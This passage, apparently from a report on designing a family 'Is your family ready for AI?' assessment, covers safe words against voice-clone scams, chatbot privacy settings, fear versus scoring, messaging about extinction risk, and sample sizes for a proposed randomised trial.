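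5. Parent and child: "Can AI companies train on our chats or use them to choose adverts?" They open the settings on each phone, starting with the child's, and turn these options off.

The final screen lists what the family has done and what is left, and the parent picks a day for each remaining job. A reminder arrives a week later if anything is unfinished. Six months later, another reminder prompts the parent to ask the grandmother and the child for the safe word.

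The assessment starts with calling back because the grandmother can do it alone, and because a family that stops after one question will still have done the most useful job. The child answers the questions about the child. Most of the jobs need doing only once, but the family has to keep rehearsing the safe word and remember the two plans.

For many families, the assessment will also be their first talk about AI safety. About 47% of American 9- to 12-year-olds say they have never had one, according to PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026). Parents may be avoiding the subject so as not to scare their children. In *Designing Human-mediated AI Guidance*, Kurashvili, Ivanchenko and colleagues (2026) interviewed six parents about preparing for fires, floods and other emergencies, and found that they worried about frightening their children and lacked simple explanations.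 Some thought preparing was less urgent than everyday chores, or was the school's job. The researchers recommend breaking preparation into manageable steps and practising them together. Six interviews can't show that this works, but the recommendation fits the other evidence.

The example has weaknesses. Getting three people together is harder than reaching one, and some families will never manage it. A 12-year-old with a secret account may not mention it in front of a parent, so question 3 might falsely reassure the parent. This risk is a reason to treat the answer as the start of a conversation.

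### The same family with a score and a scare

| | Example above | Version that scores and frightens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | One sentence about copied voices, followed by a job | "Scammers need three seconds of your child's voice. Is your family next?" and a recording of a girl crying |
| Who answers | Parent, child and grandmother | One parent |
| Typical question | "Does Grandma have two relatives' numbers saved?" | "How often do you talk to your family about AI scams?" |
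| Ending | Jobs done, jobs left and a day for each | "82 out of 100: you are an AI-Safe Family!" |
| A week later | A reminder about an unfinished job | A newsletter about a new scam |

Suppose the mother takes the frightening version alone. She scores 82 because she talks about scams, has strong passwords and doubts what she reads online. The score doesn't account for the grandmother having no phone numbers saved, or for the child having a chatbot account with an adult's date of birth. The mother feels relieved and changes nothing at home.

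The recording might still do some good. Frightening messages have a positive effect on average, and a crying child will hold a parent's attention better than a question about saved numbers. Putting the instruction to hang up and ring back straight after the recording would remove most of the objection to using fear, but the score would still be a problem.

### Families with little time, money or digital skill

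The families that most need help may find an online assessment hardest to use. A single parent with two jobs may have five minutes, which is enough for the first question. Parents who don't have five minutes should be able to postpone the assessment. Story and colleagues cite a study by Frik and colleagues in which people were less likely to dismiss prompts about security updates and two-step logins altogether if they could choose to be reminded later.

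Cost is a smaller barrier here than it was for radon, because all five jobs in the example are free. The assessment should never end by selling the family a security product. The designer should not assume that everyone owns a recent smartphone. A card beside a landline can hold two phone numbers and the if-then plan.

Limited digital skill is a bigger obstacle. ADM+S Centre's *Whose voice is it anyway?* (2026) describes how Australian researchers developed public materials about AI voice scams, including printed cards and workshop guides for libraries and community centres. From their workshops with digital mentors, they concluded that people often learn about AI better from local people they trust than from technical documents or online courses. They also stress that shame stops people from talking about being scammed. A verdict such as "AI just fooled you!" could embarrass someone who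 already feels stupid around computers.

The Australian project did not test whether the cards change what people do. But the fraud lesson described earlier did little for people with low scores on cognitive tests, and the home safety programmes with the best results sent someone to the house. A librarian who sits with an older man while he saves his daughter's number is more like those visits than a web page is. This help takes staff time, so a provider could offer the online version to everyone and a librarian's help to people who get stuck.

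### Risks that no household can reduce

Families cannot reduce some AI risks through household measures such as safe words or privacy settings. The largest of these risks is loss of control, in which people can no longer control advanced AI systems and the systems do enormous harm, up to human extinction. A designer who asks only questions that lead to an action the family can take would leave this risk out, and many families would notice the omission.

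In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

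#### What messages about extinction do

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits, and a control group read none. In the two American experiments with a comparable question, the catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. One experiment gave tentative evidence that people thought present harms would matter less (−0.42 on a ten-point scale), but a larger one found no such drop (+0.11).

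A paragraph about extinction would therefore probably not distract a family from the risk of scam calls. But the participants read headlines and answered questions in one online session in 2024. The researchers also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but the article presents results only for beliefs.

A live event can move people's beliefs too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the danger of superhuman AI. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group,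 and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The surveys did not cover what anyone did afterwards.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence against messages about extinction. The study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who picked the most and least compelling from sets of four. Its aim was to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. Of the six themes, jobs and children did best and extinction did worst.

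Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, attribute this to avoidance. They think that reminders of death make people defensive, that few people can connect an AI takeover to their own lives, and that people are likely to dismiss a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But the Harvard newcomers did not dismiss it, and participants in the headline experiments also became more concerned. The message test made people choose between messages, so it could only rank them. A message about extinction could come last and still move some people to act. Picking a message in a survey also takes much less effort than writing to a politician.

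#### Whether to tell families anyway

One reason to tell families about a danger that could affect their children is that adults have a right to know, and they can vote. Another is that if a tool called "Is your family ready for AI?" covers only scams and chatbots, parents may wrongly conclude that five small tasks have dealt with the whole problem.

The best reason to leave a frightening risk out of the assessment is that parents who see no workable remedy may avoid the subject, as the extended parallel process model predicts. They might skip the rest of the assessment, including the steps that would protect them. Nobody appears to have tested whether fear of one AI risk makes people less likely to act on another. The experiments above show only that it does not make them less concerned about the other risk, and people who are concerned often don't act.

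A designer can put the household jobs first, then offer an optional page for adults on risks that nothing in the home reduces. That page should state this limit plainly and give parents something to do as citizens, such as editing and sending a prepared message to their elected representative. A school or library may have to stay neutral between parties, so the message could ask for the representative's view on independent safety tests for AI companies without demanding a particular law. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

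The page should not exaggerate what one letter does. Its effect is tiny and depends on other people writing too, so parents will have little confidence that it works. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable policy change since 1945. This shows that organised groups can succeed, but not how often they fail. Suggesting a local group that meets more than once may be better than suggesting a single letter, at least for parents who have the time.

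### Does an assessment let companies off the hook?

Critics could object that a family checklist gives parents a job that belongs to AI companies. If a chatbot gives a 13-year-old dangerous advice, the company can fix the chatbot for millions of children at once, while each parent can only supervise one home. A company could also point to the checklist after something goes wrong and argue that the parents had the means to prevent it. The burden would fall most heavily on parents with the least time and skill.

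Parents seem to share some of this view. In National Parents Union's *Where parents actually stand on AI* (2026), 90% of American parents wanted the law to require chatbots to alert parents when a child asks about harmful behaviour, and 86% wanted to stop technology companies from harvesting children's data. The union is an advocacy group, and the word "harvesting", if the pollsters used it, encourages agreement. But independent polls found similar attitudes. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*), and 74% in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

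An assessment for families should not tell parents to monitor their child's chats. Monitoring is an endless job that parents do badly, and companies could do much to make it unnecessary. Protective defaults also reach far more children than controls that parents have to find.

It is less convincing about the other jobs. A chatbot company that behaves perfectly can't stop a scammer from using somebody else's software to imitate a grandson. Families also face these risks now, while laws take years. And parents don't appear to see the two as alternatives. In the National Parents Union's September poll, 85% wanted schools to teach AI safety, so at least 71% wanted both this and the limit on data collection:

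86 + 85 − 100 = 71

An assessment could also put pressure on companies. Whenever a family has to turn off a setting that could have been off by default, the tool could record this in an anonymous public count. A regulator would then learn, for example, how many 12-year-olds had personalised advertising switched on. This would work only if the tool's provider took no money from those companies.

Finishing a checklist might make parents less interested in regulation, because they feel they have dealt with the problem. They would then be falsely reassured about AI's risks to society rather than its risks at home. Researchers could test this in a trial, but not with the polls.

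### The missing trial

Everything above borrows from other fields, so the rules could be wrong for families and AI. A randomised trial could test them with three groups of families:

- The control group answers the questions from a conventional scored quiz but sees no score, only a link to general advice about AI.
- The scored group answers the same questions after a frightening introduction and gets a score with a title such as "AI-Safe Family".
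- The action group does an assessment like the five-question example, with the reminders.

The control group has to answer the questions too, so that researchers can compare high scorers with similar control families and detect false reassurance. But answering questions about a behaviour can itself change that behaviour, which is known as the question–behaviour effect. If this effect is as small as in the best studies (an effect size of 0.07), the share of control families with a safe word would rise from 20% to about 22%, and the trial would slightly understate the effects of both tools.

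Researchers should recruit through schools and libraries, not among parents already searching for a quiz. They should also offer the paper card and a helper to anyone in the action group who can't use the online version.

#### Recorded outcomes

A computer or a researcher should record the main outcome. For example, two relatives who live apart could each type the family's safe word into a form that compares the answers and stores only whether they match. This test is stricter than asking whether the family has a safe word, because both people have to remember it. Researchers could also ask the child to open the account settings during a short video call, and note the date of birth and the privacy options.

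A staged phone call would be the most realistic test. Grandparents who had agreed in advance would get a call at an unannounced time from an actor claiming that a relative needs a small sum of money. The actor would stop within a minute and explain the test, and the researchers would record whether the grandparent hung up, rang the relative or asked for the safe word. The story should be mild, such as a broken phone, because a fake kidnapping would be cruel. Only some grandparents would agree to take part, and people who expect a test are more alert.

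A trial that measured real losses would need to be far larger. If about 0.7% of adults lose money to an AI scam each year and a tool halved that rate, detecting the difference over six months would take about 13,400 adults in each group.

Researchers could run the checks with a random half of each group after one week and with every family after six months. The early check could itself change behaviour, because asking control families for a safe word teaches them that such a thing exists. If the half checked early did better at six months, the early check had worked as a reminder.

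#### How many families

Suppose that 20% of control families have a working safe word after six months, which is close to the 18% who said they had created one in the Malwarebytes survey. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool does nothing. The number of families in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.20)²

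n = 7.84 × 0.3475 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last is the difference that researchers want to detect, squared. Because of the square, small effects need very large trials:

| Rise in the share of families with a working safe word | Families needed in each group |
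|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 290 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 |

The trial would need more than 3,270 families (three groups of 1,090) because it involves three comparisons between groups, and each adds a chance of a false positive. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by three, the simplest correction, raises the number to about 1,450 per group. If a quarter of families drop out within six months, researchers would have to start with about 1,930 per group, or 5,800 in all, nearly four times as many as in the trial of the family media plan. The one-week check would include only half the families, so it could detect only larger differences.

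Story and colleagues show why researchers should also fix the analysis in advance. They registered their experiment before collecting any data, but later replaced the planned correction for three comparisons with a less strict one that controls false positives equally well, and they disclosed the change. Under the original correction, the benefit of giving information without a plan (p = 0.020) would not have been significant.

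Researchers should report the results twice, first for only the families that stayed and then for all families, counting those that dropped out as unprotected. They should also ask all three groups how safe they feel from AI scams and whether they support stricter rules for AI companies. If high scorers in the scored group feel safer than similar control families but are no more likely to have a working safe word, the score has given them false reassurance. If parents in the action group support regulation less than those in the control group, that would support the critics of checklists.

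The trial would show whether the whole package works better than a link to general advice, but not whether any improvement came from the reminders, the phone call to the grandmother or the absence of a score. If the package doesn't work better, the money would be better spent on safer defaults.
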